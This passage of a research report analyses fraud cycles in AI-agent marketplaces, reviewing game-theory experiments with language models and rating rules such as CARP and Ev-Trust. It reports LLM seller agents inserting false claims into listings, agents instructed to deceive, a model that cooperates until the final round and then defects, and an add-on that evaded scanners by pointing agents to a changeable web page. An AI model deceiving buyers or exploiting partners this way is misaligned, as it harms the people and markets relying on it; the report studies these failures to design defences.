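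To measure vigilance, the platform would need to record how often users or their agents look at an add-on's files or scan results before installing it. If, over several rounds, checks per installation fell before every rise in fraud and recovered afterward, that would be strong evidence of a cycle. An experiment that held the rate of checking constant in some randomly chosen categories and let it vary in the others would be better still. Waves caused by falling vigilance should fade only in the categories where checking is constant, while waves caused by new users or new tools should reach both groups.

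Upload dates alone will become less useful for dating attacks. Li, Wu and colleagues report that in June 2026 security researchers distributed an add-on whose files were harmless but directed agents to an outside web page that the researchers could change later. The add-on reached more than 26,000 agents and passed every scanner that examined it. A record based on uploads would date such an attack to the day the add-on appeared, possibly months before it did any harm, so investigators would also need to know when victims lost data or money.

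Old files matter as much as new measurements, because running one scanner over several years of uploads would remove the effect of changing scanners. ClawHub's public archive would have allowed this, but it became inaccessible between March and June. Xiong and Zhang kept a copy, which ends on March 20.

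## Whether AI agents meet the conditions for cycles

Records of fraud among AI agents are still too short to show exploitation returning because it had declined. Experiments can approach the question from the other side, by testing whether the agents behave as the models of cycles assume. The argument that agent populations will cycle has four premises:

- Profitable strategies spread, because operators copy what earns money.
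- Exploiters keep arriving, even after a market has got rid of them.
- Defences weaken when nobody attacks, so later exploiters find easier victims.
- Correction comes late, so fraud keeps growing after it has become common enough to justify a response.

Cycles require profitable strategies to spread, since otherwise a successful fraud would remain an isolated case. They also require exploiters to keep arriving, or a market could remove them for good, and defences to weaken, or new exploiters would fail. Late correction is less essential, because the checking game cycles without any delay, but delay makes its swings grow.

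Seven studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on these premises. None reports a cycle, but three of them could not have produced one.

### What selection favours

Copying profitable agents helps exploiters only if exploitation is profitable, which depends on the rules of the market. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the trust game. In each game, at least one player is tempted to cheat, but everyone does better if nobody cheats. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and each combination of models played three times.

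The researchers compared the basic games with versions that added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, or meet new partners and see a record of their past deals. They could let a mediator with a published plan choose for them, or sign contracts to pay each other depending on what each did. The researchers put the average payoffs into a version of the replicator equation and ran it for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of the six models.

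| Arrangement | Gain from cooperation achieved at the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated deals with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of their deals | 32% | Not run |
| The same, plus the records of their past partners | 23% | Not run |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In games without repeated deals, mediators or contracts, selection removed most of the little cooperation there was. When one of these was added, selection raised cooperation to between 90% and 100%. It did so by reducing the share of models that had cheated even where honesty earned more, mainly GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The spread of profitable strategies can therefore stabilise honest dealing as well as destroy it.

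Public records, the arrangement closest to the situation of the retailer's agent, which deals with strangers, worked worst. They worked even less well when they included information about the partners' own partners. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Tewolde and colleagues could not run selection on these results because partners changed every round, so there was no payoff for each pair of models. Nobody therefore knows what selection would do under public records, the arrangement that matters most for open markets.

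The six models could in principle have displaced one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. In one run that the researchers show step by step, a public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B went from second-highest earner to second-lowest as the population changed. But the researchers measured each model's payoffs once and kept them fixed. A model's share of the population could grow or shrink, but the model could not become less careful, and no new exploiter could enter.

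*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) included agents with instructions to deceive where that helped. Other agents had instructions to cooperate without exploiting anyone, and others simply to maximise their score. All of them ran on the model Kimi K2. Each agent wrote a program to play for it, and could read the program its opponent had just used before writing the next one. The researchers ran ten contests of ten rounds for each pairing and applied the replicator equation to the average payoffs.

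The outcome depended on the game. In a game where two players collected coins on a grid and could take each other's, the score maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. Deceivers did not earn much more than their opponents, but once they were common, neither of the other types could easily displace them. This is closer to the markets where the starting point decides between two outcomes than to a cycle. The measured payoffs did not have the structure that lets three types cycle, in which each can invade one of the others in turn.

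In both studies, the researchers imposed the rule that higher earnings lead to growth. Their results show what would happen if operators copied profitable agents, not how reliably operators do so. The outcome also depends on how agents are selected for copying. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the agents' prompts evolved. Selection by individual earnings, which an operator applies when it copies its highest earner, made the prompts collapse into defection, whereas selection between whole groups kept them cooperative.

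### What happens to exploiters that arrive

Attackers were still uploading malicious add-ons to ClawHub in May, using a method from February. This fraud gives stronger support than any experiment to the premise that exploiters keep arriving. Experiments can, however, show how newcomers fare once they have joined.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models from three American companies (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. The study used the payoffs to simulate a population of 12 agents, in which copies of high earners gradually replaced the others until all 12 were of one type. It ran the simulation 500 times for each starting mix.

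*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied the same design to four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. This time GPT-5.4 Mini turned every strategy into code, so that differences in programming skill would not distort the comparison. The table shows the share of runs in which aggressive agents took over, as a range across the 12 combinations of model and prompt in each study.

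| Starting population | If chance alone decided | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third aggressive | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| One third aggressive, 10% of moves go wrong | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Two thirds aggressive | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Two thirds aggressive, 10% of moves go wrong | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Without errors, aggressive agents nearly always did worse than chance, even when they started as a large majority. Errors removed much of this disadvantage. They also expose a weakness in rules that punish every defection, such as tit-for-tat, because those rules punish accidental defections too.

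These runs could not have shown a cycle, because each one ended as soon as one type took over. The payoffs are better evidence of whether a cycle could start. With the plainest prompt and no errors, two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies averaged 2.98 a round against each other, while an aggressive strategy averaged only 1.89 against a cooperative one. In all 24 combinations of model and prompt across the two studies, a lone aggressive agent would have earned less than the cooperators around it, so exploiters arriving one at a time would have died out each time.

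The reason is that the cooperative strategies retaliate, and matches of 1,000 rounds give them time to do so. In the reciprocity cycle, defectors can return only after unconditional cooperators have replaced the retaliators. That replacement could not happen here because each type was a fixed collection of 25 strategies. Selection could change the balance between types but not the strategies within them. The studies therefore show that retaliation works while agents use it, but not whether agents would keep using it.

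Exploiters may also arrive in large numbers at once, as they did at ClawHub, so the populations that start with an aggressive majority are less artificial than they look.

Of these researchers, only Huynh and colleagues allow a steady trickle of newcomers. Their game lasts ten rounds. Six players start with 40 units each, and every round each of them pays nothing, two units or four units into a common pool. Unless the total reaches 120 by the end, a catastrophe destroys whatever the players have left, with a probability they know in advance. Five models (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) played 3,950 games. The researchers then used some of the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which one model at a time could invade another.

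When all six members of a population played in one game, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute least. Players in the same game face the same pool and the same catastrophe, so whichever contributes less ends up with more. When the risk of catastrophe was 90%, groups shaped by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk was at least 50%. A marketplace that compares each agent only with its immediate rivals could therefore reward free riding that a comparison across the whole market would penalise.

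This design allows models to replace one another indefinitely, so a cycle could occur. But the main results are the shares of time each model would dominate in the long run, which don't show the order in which models replace one another. All newcomers also came from the same five models, so none was built to exploit whichever model was dominant.

### Whether defences weaken when nobody attacks

Defences can weaken because agents become less careful with partners that have proved reliable, or because agents that skip a defence replace those that keep it. The best evidence for the first process is Chen's escape-room experiment, in which four of six models checked a reliable teammate far less often than they would have without memory.

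The open-source games seem to show something similar. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. But the model that wrote the programs could still read the opponent's last program before writing a new one. A language model acting as judge found that only 9.9% of the later changes were unrelated to what the opponent had done. The agents apparently inspected their opponents' code while writing programs instead of during play, so they had not necessarily become less vigilant.

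Some models have little defence against exploitation to begin with. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that followed fixed rules. Two of the opponents tried to extort more than their share, and two were generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent.

Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, were trained mainly to follow instructions. On average, they cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous partners. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had just exploited it than after both had cooperated. Such agents are already close to the unconditional cooperators that, in the reciprocity cycle, normally take over only after a long period of cooperation, so an exploiter that meets them does not have to wait for vigilance to fade.

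The three models trained to reason step by step distinguished better between the opponents, with an average gap of 29 percentage points. Their weakness was that they often defected when lasting cooperation would have earned more. The written reasoning of one of them, Qwen3-8B, shows why. The model calculated the expected payoff of a single round, in which defection is always better, and ignored the rounds that would follow. Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the models that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap for Qwen3-8B rose from 53 to 80 points, but the same sentence did not help Llama.

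Agents that never retaliate can also affect how the others behave. In groups of five copies of one model, Jung and colleagues told two agents to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. The other three cooperated more if the model was a reasoning model and less if it was an instruction-following model. The decrease is what one would expect if a lack of retaliation invites defection.

None of this shows a defence weakening through disuse. The opponents in the two-player games followed the same rules throughout, and every game began without history. A direct test would give an agent a long run of honest partners, then a cheat, and compare its response with that of an agent that met a cheat immediately. A language model's underlying tendencies do not fade by themselves between conversations. An agent's behaviour can change through its memory, edits to its instructions or a new version of the model,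 so whether a market's defences weaken depends heavily on what operators do when cheating is rare.

### How agents correct their course

A buyer that corrects late must at least respond to danger, but most of the models in the game of shared catastrophe barely did. Four of the five contributed about the same amount at every level of risk from 10% to 100%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, yet they hardly changed their contributions. In the original experiment, half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

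Agents this insensitive would not produce the cycle in the checking game, because that cycle depends on buyers adjusting how often they check to the amount of fraud. A fixed share of checking buyers would lead to lasting honesty if it were above the one-third threshold and to lasting, universal cheating if it were below.

The models did respond to their partners, some faster than others. Huynh and colleagues grouped each model with five scripted players that never contributed. After six rounds, an agent contributing its usual two units per round has put in 12. Even if all six players then contributed the maximum for the last four rounds, they would add only 96, so the group can no longer reach the target of 120. The table shows what each model contributed before and after failure became certain.

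| Model | Units paid before the outcome was certain | Units paid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

Some early payments make sense for an agent that does not yet know its partners. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite kept paying its normal share until success was impossible, and Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying even after that. The experiment did not display the pool's running total, so arithmetic errors may explain part of the waste.

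Sometimes a failure leaves no time for correction. When a group entered the final round needing one equal share from each member to reach the target, Qwen3-235B contributed nothing 92% of the time. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The other five agents had no earlier warning, because Qwen3-235B had usually contributed its share in the previous nine rounds. An exploiter that behaves well until its last deal creates the same problem for buyers who judge by past conduct.

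Cooperation did not keep rising and falling in a large population of agents that received information promptly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) placed language-model agents on networks from an earlier experiment with people. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and saw what they had done in the previous round. The researchers compared nine open models and used the one that best matched the human data, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the human players.

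The agents produced that pattern differently from humans. After defecting, agents on the grid network responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to humans. A human-like collective result is therefore weak evidence that AI agents will keep behaving like people when conditions change. Local swings can also occur while the total stays steady, as the optional prisoner's dilemma on a grid showed.

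### Which designs could have shown a cycle

| Study | Can one strategy replace another? | Do newcomers arrive? | Can agents change their conduct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Yes | No | Not during selection | Nearly full cooperation under three arrangements |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes | No | Not during selection | One stable type in one game, two in the other |
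| Zúñiga Bolívar, American models | Until one type takes over | No | Only within a match | One type takes over |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models | Until one type takes over | No | Only within a match | One type takes over |
| Huynh and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from five models | Not during selection | Favoured model depends on population size |
| Jung and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Weak or short-sighted retaliation |
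| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Early fall in cooperation, then a plateau |

The first two designs could have shown a cycle among the types they included, and the third with selection and newcomers could have contained one. The network experiment could have shown the kind of cycle Galla found between two learning players who are never replaced. No study combined replacement, newcomers and agents whose vigilance could change, as the four premises describe.

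Such an experiment would also have to run for a long time. In the earlier ten-round example, unconditional cooperators needed about 260 generations to become common enough for defectors to return. A thousand steps of the replicator equation would easily cover that, but they take little compute only because researchers measure the payoffs beforehand. If agents' conduct changed during the run, researchers would have to keep measuring payoffs by running more games between language models. They could save money by introducing newcomers more often or making each check reduce an agent's payoff by more, which should speed up the cycle.

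### People design and supervise agents

People instruct AI agents rather than breed them. They also watch the agents' results and can switch them off, so a developer could keep a defence that selection would otherwise remove. This is a serious objection to expecting cycles among AI agents, because their conduct can change completely without any reproduction.

Instructions alone had large effects in these experiments. In the game of shared catastrophe, Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units, from 18 under a prompt with the same neutral wording but no stated goal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20's hardly changed. The reminder in Jung and colleagues' experiment was also a single sentence. An operator that noticed an agent retaliating too little might be able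 to fix the problem within minutes.

Design can promote exploitation just as quickly. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points. When no arrangement discouraged cheating, the models almost always cheated, except for the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Even an innocent request for improvement can do harm, as when one of Zúñiga Bolívar's prompt styles had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies. When two thirds of the population started out aggressive, this rewriting raised the share of takeovers by Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies from 12% to 59%, because it made them earn much more.

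Whether supervision prevents a cycle depends on who supervises and what incentives they have. An operator that supervises its own agent bears the cost of each check, while much of the benefit of deterring fraud goes to other buyers, so it may well remove a check that the market as a whole needs. A platform has more reason and more power to preserve defences. At ClawHub, for example, administrators ended the first wave of malicious uploads by deleting the listings. Supervision is therefore most likely to prevent a cycle in a market whose owner supervises it closely, and least likely to in an open registry where each operator supervises only its own agent. The experiments cannot show how much supervision helps, because none of them let a person intervene during play.

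### When one model runs thousands of agents

The replicator equation describes gradual change, but most agents run on a few language models, and a new version can change how thousands of them behave on the same day. Zúñiga Bolívar compared two of the American models with results that Willis and colleagues published for earlier models from the same companies. The table gives the share of runs in which aggressive strategies took over, with the plainest prompt and no errors.

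| | One third aggressive at the start | Two thirds aggressive at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% |

Changing the Claude model made almost no difference in a balanced population, but with an aggressive majority, the newer models from both companies resisted takeover much better. A test in one kind of population can therefore miss how a new model will behave in another. The earlier study probably used only 100 runs per condition, so small differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 Mini is also a smaller type of model than ChatGPT-4o, not simply its next version.

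The effect of a new release varies by company. With the prompt that asked for rewriting, takeovers from an aggressive majority rose from 50% to 59% between the two Claude models and fell from 49% to 28% between the two OpenAI models. Rates also differ between companies in the same country. In balanced populations with the plainest prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese models, while the averages for the four Chinese and the four American models were both 5%.

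A jump caused by a release could start a cycle, though it is not itself a cycle because its cause comes from outside the market. Suppose the checking game is at rest, with 10% of sellers cheating and a third of buyers checking. Half of the buyers run on the same model, and an update lowers their rate of checking from 33% to 13%. The overall rate drops to 23%, so cheating earns more than honesty. Under the game's equations, fraud would climb to about 16%, then fall below 6% and keep moving between those levels. The update would determine when the first wave began, and the reactions of buyers and sellers would cause all the later ones.

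Frequent model releases would make such a pattern hard to see. If each wave lasted a year and buyers' models changed every few months, every release would change the market's course before the wave had finished. The fraud rate might keep rising and falling, but at irregular intervals.

A shared model may also make agents react more alike. On the grid network, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people but only 7 among the Llama 4 agents. The study's second-best model also showed little variety. A market where most buyers use the same model would therefore have less of the diversity that can damp swings when information arrives late.

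The results are becoming outdated for the same reason. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each released a newer generation than any of the models these studies tested, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 also had successors. The models Jung and colleagues tested were both old and small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so their failure to retaliate may be weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The general findings about selection will probably last longer than the scores of particular models, because they depend more on which strategies are profitable than on which company's model uses them.

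### Whether faster warnings would end the cycle

Human buyers may take weeks to hear about a dishonest seller. A cheated agent could warn every other buyer's agent within seconds, which would remove much of the delay that makes swings grow.

Language models respond to information about a stranger's past conduct. Jung and colleagues showed models a score for an opponent's past conduct before a single round of play. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-following models 37 points more. In the *CoopEval* games with public records, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round.

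That response is strong but crude. Some of those partners had presumably defected to punish a cheat, and other agents then treated them as cheats. The longer record could have revealed the difference, but it led to less cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with public records, showing the models fewer past rounds also tended to increase cooperation. Sending agents more warnings could therefore spread distrust to honest sellers unless the agents became better at interpreting the warnings. Competitors could exploit the same weakness with false warnings, much as anyone with three accounts could get a rival's add-on hidden on ClawHub.

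Sharing warnings quickly also helps only if some buyer has first checked a seller or suffered a loss. Buyers that rely on each other's warnings have less reason to check sellers themselves, and when faults in the work are hard to see, a cheated buyer may never realise it was cheated. Rapid sharing should therefore work best against obvious frauds, such as stolen payments, and worst against mediocre analysis sold as good.

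Even a prompt and accurate warning about a seller is useful only while the seller keeps the same account. If new accounts are free, a cheat can switch to a new one after every sale, and the warning will reach other buyers after the cheat has abandoned the old account.

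## Rating rules that keep honesty profitable

A bad rating deters a seller only if the seller wants to keep its account. Even if new accounts are expensive enough that most sellers want to keep theirs, the platform still has to decide how much a complaint should reduce a seller's future sales.

Suppose cheating on a deal earns a seller an extra $30. Misled buyers complain 55% of the time, and satisfied buyers complain by mistake 5% of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of a complaint by 50 percentage points, so a complaint has to cost the seller more than $60 in future profit to make cheating unprofitable. At that level, mistaken complaints cost an honest seller about $3 a sale, which it can probably afford.

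Buyers may examine a well-known seller's claims less closely. If only 15% of the buyers it misleads complain, each complaint has to cost the seller more than $300 to make cheating unprofitable. At that penalty, mistakes cost an honest seller $15 a sale, so one that earns $10 a sale would do better to leave. Strategic sellers will cheat at any level of reputation where it is profitable, so a stable rule has to make cheating unprofitable at every level without driving out honest sellers.

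### Penalties that start above the normal level of complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a rule called CARP for platforms that cannot check sellers' claims. The platform sees only the share of a seller's buyers who complain in each round. If the seller misleads a share *H* of them, that share is on average

$$D = p_d H + p_f(1-H),$$

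where $p_d$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains and $p_f$ the chance that a satisfied one does.

Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which buyers see as a rating of up to five stars, and sellers with better reputations sell more. After each round, the reputation recovers a fraction $\rho$ of its distance from 1 and loses a penalty *P*:

$$r_{\text{next}} = r + \rho(1-r) - P.$$

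A penalty proportional to complaints, *P* = *cD*, can badly damage an honest seller's reputation. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's sales draw mistaken complaints, the recovery rate is 0.1 and *c* is 1. Complaints subtract 0.05 from its reputation *r* in every round, and recovery adds 0.1(1 − *r*). The two balance at *r* = 0.5, so a seller that never cheats ends up with half the maximum reputation. Doubling the penalty to deter more cheats would reduce its reputation to zero.

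CARP instead uses

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\;D-\tau).$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, about 7.5% in the experiments. The honest seller's complaint rate of 5% is below it, so the penalty is zero and the seller's reputation recovers to 1.

The factor $1+\lambda r$ makes penalties grow with reputation. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ at about 3.6, so for the same excess complaints, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. This compensates for their assumption that a buyer misled by the most trusted seller is 4.6 times less likely to complain. The platform cannot measure that drop in complaints because it never learns which buyers the seller misled.

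The researchers tested the rule in simulated markets of 30 sellers, with products from real catalogues. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 96% under each of three standard rating methods. The markets ran for only five rounds, so these results probably understate the difference. Under the flat penalty in the example above, an honest seller that starts with a reputation of 1 still has about 0.8 after five rounds, well above the 0.5 it will eventually reach.

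### Where the tolerance fails

Honest sellers stay below the tolerance only if their complaint rates stay close to the average. A seller with 1,000 sales a round nearly always does, but one with 20 sales exceeds the 7.5% tolerance whenever two or more buyers complain by mistake, which happens in about a quarter of rounds. If *c* is 1, the smaller seller's reputation will average only about 0.63. Judging small sellers over several rounds would help, but it would also give dishonest ones more time to cheat.

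A careful cheat can hide below the tolerance. It can mislead a share

$$\frac{\tau - p_f}{p_d - p_f}$$

of its buyers without any penalty. If misled buyers complain 92% of the time about an unknown seller, that share is about 3%. If they complain only 20% of the time about a top-rated one, it is 17%. Steeper penalties for well-rated sellers don't help here, because they multiply an excess of zero.

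Yang and colleagues told language-model sellers about the tolerance and asked them to stay just under it. The sellers misjudged it badly. Between 47% and 77% of the claims they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. More capable agents may do better, especially since they can tell from a falling rating when they have gone too far.

The rule can stop working if too many sellers cheat. The platform has to know the normal level of complaints, which CARP estimates from the sellers with the fewest, assuming that nearly honest sellers are the largest group. Suppose honest sellers draw complaints from 5% of buyers and cheats from 30%. The platform sets its tolerance at 1.5 times the 25th-percentile complaint rate. While more than a quarter of sellers are honest, the tolerance is 7.5%. Once cheats make up more than three quarters, the 25th-percentile rate jumps to 30% and the tolerance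 to 45%, so cheats face no penalty.

The ClawHub wave would not have come close to this threshold, since Koi first counted a malicious share of 12%, but an operator with enough Sybil accounts could reach it. A lower percentile would be harder to manipulate but would worsen the problem with small sellers. About 36% of honest sellers with 20 sales get no complaints in a given round, so in a market of such sellers the 25th percentile, and therefore the tolerance, would be zero. It would be safer to measure the normal rate while the market is known to be healthy and to leave the tolerance unchanged during a sudden influx.

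### Whether AI sellers respond to lost sales

Yang and colleagues tested four models as sellers: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims they added to listings were false, despite instructions to be honest. The prompts that created the pressure partly explain this. One told the seller that its only objective was to beat competitors, and another told it to "Ignore generic disclaimers". Real operators might give similarly contradictory instructions, but the figures don't show how often models lie without such pressure.

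CARP's penalty alone protected buyers by reducing the liars' sales, but it hardly changed what the sellers wrote. To change the sellers' conduct, the researchers added SPARC, a short reflection prompt that a seller receives only after its rating has fallen. According to the prompt, the seller's last change to its listing caused the fall in rating and sales, and the seller should reverse that change.

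Sellers who saw the note only in the round after their ratings fell removed false claims while the ratings were falling, then put them back once the ratings recovered and the notes stopped. Each phase caused the next, as in the build-and-spend cycle, but these sellers returned to false claims because they forgot the lesson, not because they had planned to. Six rounds are too few to show whether the cycle would have continued.

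The swings stopped when the researchers kept a reminder in the prompt permanently after the first fall. False claims settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma, around 60 percentage points lower than for sellers that faced no penalty. The reduction was only 17 and 34 points for the other two models, which had lied less to begin with. A neutral note of similar length, sent at the same moments, made almost no difference. Explaining in every round that false claims hurt ratings and sales left false claims near 50%.

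Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest and were not simply following instructions. The evidence is incomplete, because the note tells sellers to reverse the last change, and no group received the note without also facing a penalty. An operator also decides whether its agent reads such notes, and has reason to keep them if it wants steady sales but not if it plans a quick fraud.

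### Trust as part of expected income

CARP needs a platform that collects complaints. Ev-Trust, a mechanism from 2025 that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ev-Trust*, describe in a revised version, is meant for markets where agents keep their own records. A buyer's trust in a seller is a weighted average of its own experience and what others report:

$$T = \omega\,T_{\text{direct}} + (1-\omega)\,T_{\text{reported}}.$$

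A buyer's direct trust in a seller starts at 0.5, and the buyer updates it after each job using two measurements. The first is how closely the seller's reply matches the request in meaning. This score is zero if the reply breaks an explicit requirement, such as a format. The second is how far the reply departs from the seller's usual style and content, since a sudden change may mean that the seller has switched to fraud. For reported trust, the buyer multiplies its trust in each neighbour by that neighbour's trust in the seller, then averages the results. If the buyer trusts a neighbour at 0.9 and that neighbour trusts the seller at 0.8, the product is 0.72.

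Neither measurement shows whether the work is correct. A false sales analysis that is on topic and in the seller's usual style would score well. In the simulations, sellers that always did low-effort, poor work took part in 14% of interactions, compared with 10% under EigenTrust, an older method that combines everyone's ratings into one score.

A seller counts its future business when it decides whether to cheat. Suppose it receives a payment *R*, good work costs it *k*, and fraud costs it *δ*, including any penalty. A trusted seller's chance of being chosen is higher than a distrusted one's by an amount *S*, and *α* is the weight the seller gives to future business. Honesty then earns more than fraud by

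$$\alpha R S-(k-\delta),$$

which is positive when

$$\alpha > \frac{k-\delta}{RS}.$$

In one of the simulated deals, the payment is $15 and good work costs $5. If fraud costs $1 and trust raises the chance of selection by 60 percentage points, *α* must exceed 0.44 for honesty to be more profitable than fraud. If slow or unreliable reports reduce that advantage to 10 points, *α* must exceed 2.7, so the same seller may start to cheat even though its costs haven't changed.

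Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents running on GPT-5 nano for 100 rounds, with a steady supply of newcomers of random types. The share of high-quality work rose from 79% to 98% under the new method, while the best of three older methods ended at 85%. In a separate test, malicious agents equal to 30% of the population arrived at round 60, and trust settled again at a high level. Some sellers in the simulations began honestly and then switched to fraud. They regained some trust through spells of good behaviour but remained the least trusted and earned the least.

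### What local stability leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove that full honesty is locally stable when the condition on *α* holds and honest buyers earn more than malicious ones. A small enough group of cheats will therefore shrink, but the theorem does not establish how large a group the market can survive.

That size can depend on who writes the reports. In the simulations, some malicious buyers rate good sellers badly and bad sellers well. Suppose a share *y* of buyers report truthfully and the rest report the opposite, so that the selection advantage is 0.6(2*y* − 1). With the dollar amounts above and an *α* of 1, honesty earns more by

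$$9(2y-1)-4.$$

Honesty earns a seller $5 more than fraud when everyone reports truthfully, so honesty is locally stable. The difference turns negative once fewer than 72% report truthfully, so a large enough influx of false reporters would make fraud profitable even for previously honest sellers.

In an appendix, *Ev-Trust* makes the stronger claim that the market reaches full honesty from any mixed starting point, because honest sellers always earn more than malicious ones. The study's own numerical analysis contradicts this. It finds a rest point with 19% of sellers and 24% of buyers honest, where honest and malicious sellers must earn the same. The researchers identify this point as a saddle, which attracts the market from some directions and repels it in others. The paths that lead into a saddle often separate starting points from which the market recovers from those where it doesn't.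 Wang and colleagues report tests with up to 40% malicious agents, so they did not test a market near this point.

The theorem also covers only the strategies in the model, which include honest and malicious buyers but not honest buyers that don't work out whom to trust. When nearly all sellers are honest, such buyers get the same work with less effort. They could spread as unconditional cooperators do among tit-for-tat agents. In the example, if buyers favour trusted sellers only when they use trust scores, fraud becomes profitable once fewer than 44% of buyers use the scores.

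A platform can prevent this kind of decay if it ranks sellers by reputation in its search results. Buyers that never check ratings would still send most of their business to well-rated sellers. This is a strong reason to prefer a rule that the platform applies over one that each buyer must maintain.

### How long a rating window should be

Many marketplaces display the average of a seller's recent ratings. Aperjis and Johari (2010) study this method in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*. A longer rating window makes the average more accurate but spreads the punishment for cheating over more sales.

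Suppose buyers pay $100 for work from a seller with a perfect average rating, and $1 less for each percentage point below that. Cheating saves the seller $50 and always results in one bad rating. After each sale, there is a 98% chance that the seller makes another sale.

| Rating window | Price cut after one bad rating | Expected total loss | Typical error in an honest seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|
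| 10 sales | $10 | $90 | 7 points |
| 100 sales | $1 | $42.50 | 2 points |

The shorter window deters cheating, but the longer one doesn't, because the seller may leave before bearing the full penalty. With 5% mistaken complaints, however, the shorter window also makes an honest seller's price swing by about $7 even though its conduct hasn't changed. A long record can also lead buyers to tolerate more bad deals if they see only totals, as Pei showed. In CARP, the recovery rate determines how long a bad round matters. At a rate of 0.1, a penalty loses half its effect in about seven rounds.

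Platforms can also reduce the effect of mistakes by updating ratings less often. According to *How often should reputation mechanisms update a trader's reputation profile?*, publishing a summary after every *k* sales can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating immediately, if ratings are unreliable and honest sellers have high enough profit margins. But a platform that waits for 50 sales may hide a new fraud from the next 49 buyers. Late information also makes the swings grow in the checking game. Platforms could publish ordinary ratings in batches and release reports of serious fraud immediately.

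No single window of past sales reliably detects a seller that builds a reputation and then exploits it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends comparing short-term with long-term behaviour. If a seller is honest for 190 sales and then cheats on five of the next ten, its average is still 97.5% over all 200 sales but only 50% over the last ten. The paper also proposes a separate measure of confidence that grows with the evidence, because a newcomer and a seller with 50 good and 50 bad ratings might both score 0.5.

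### When to forgive a bad record

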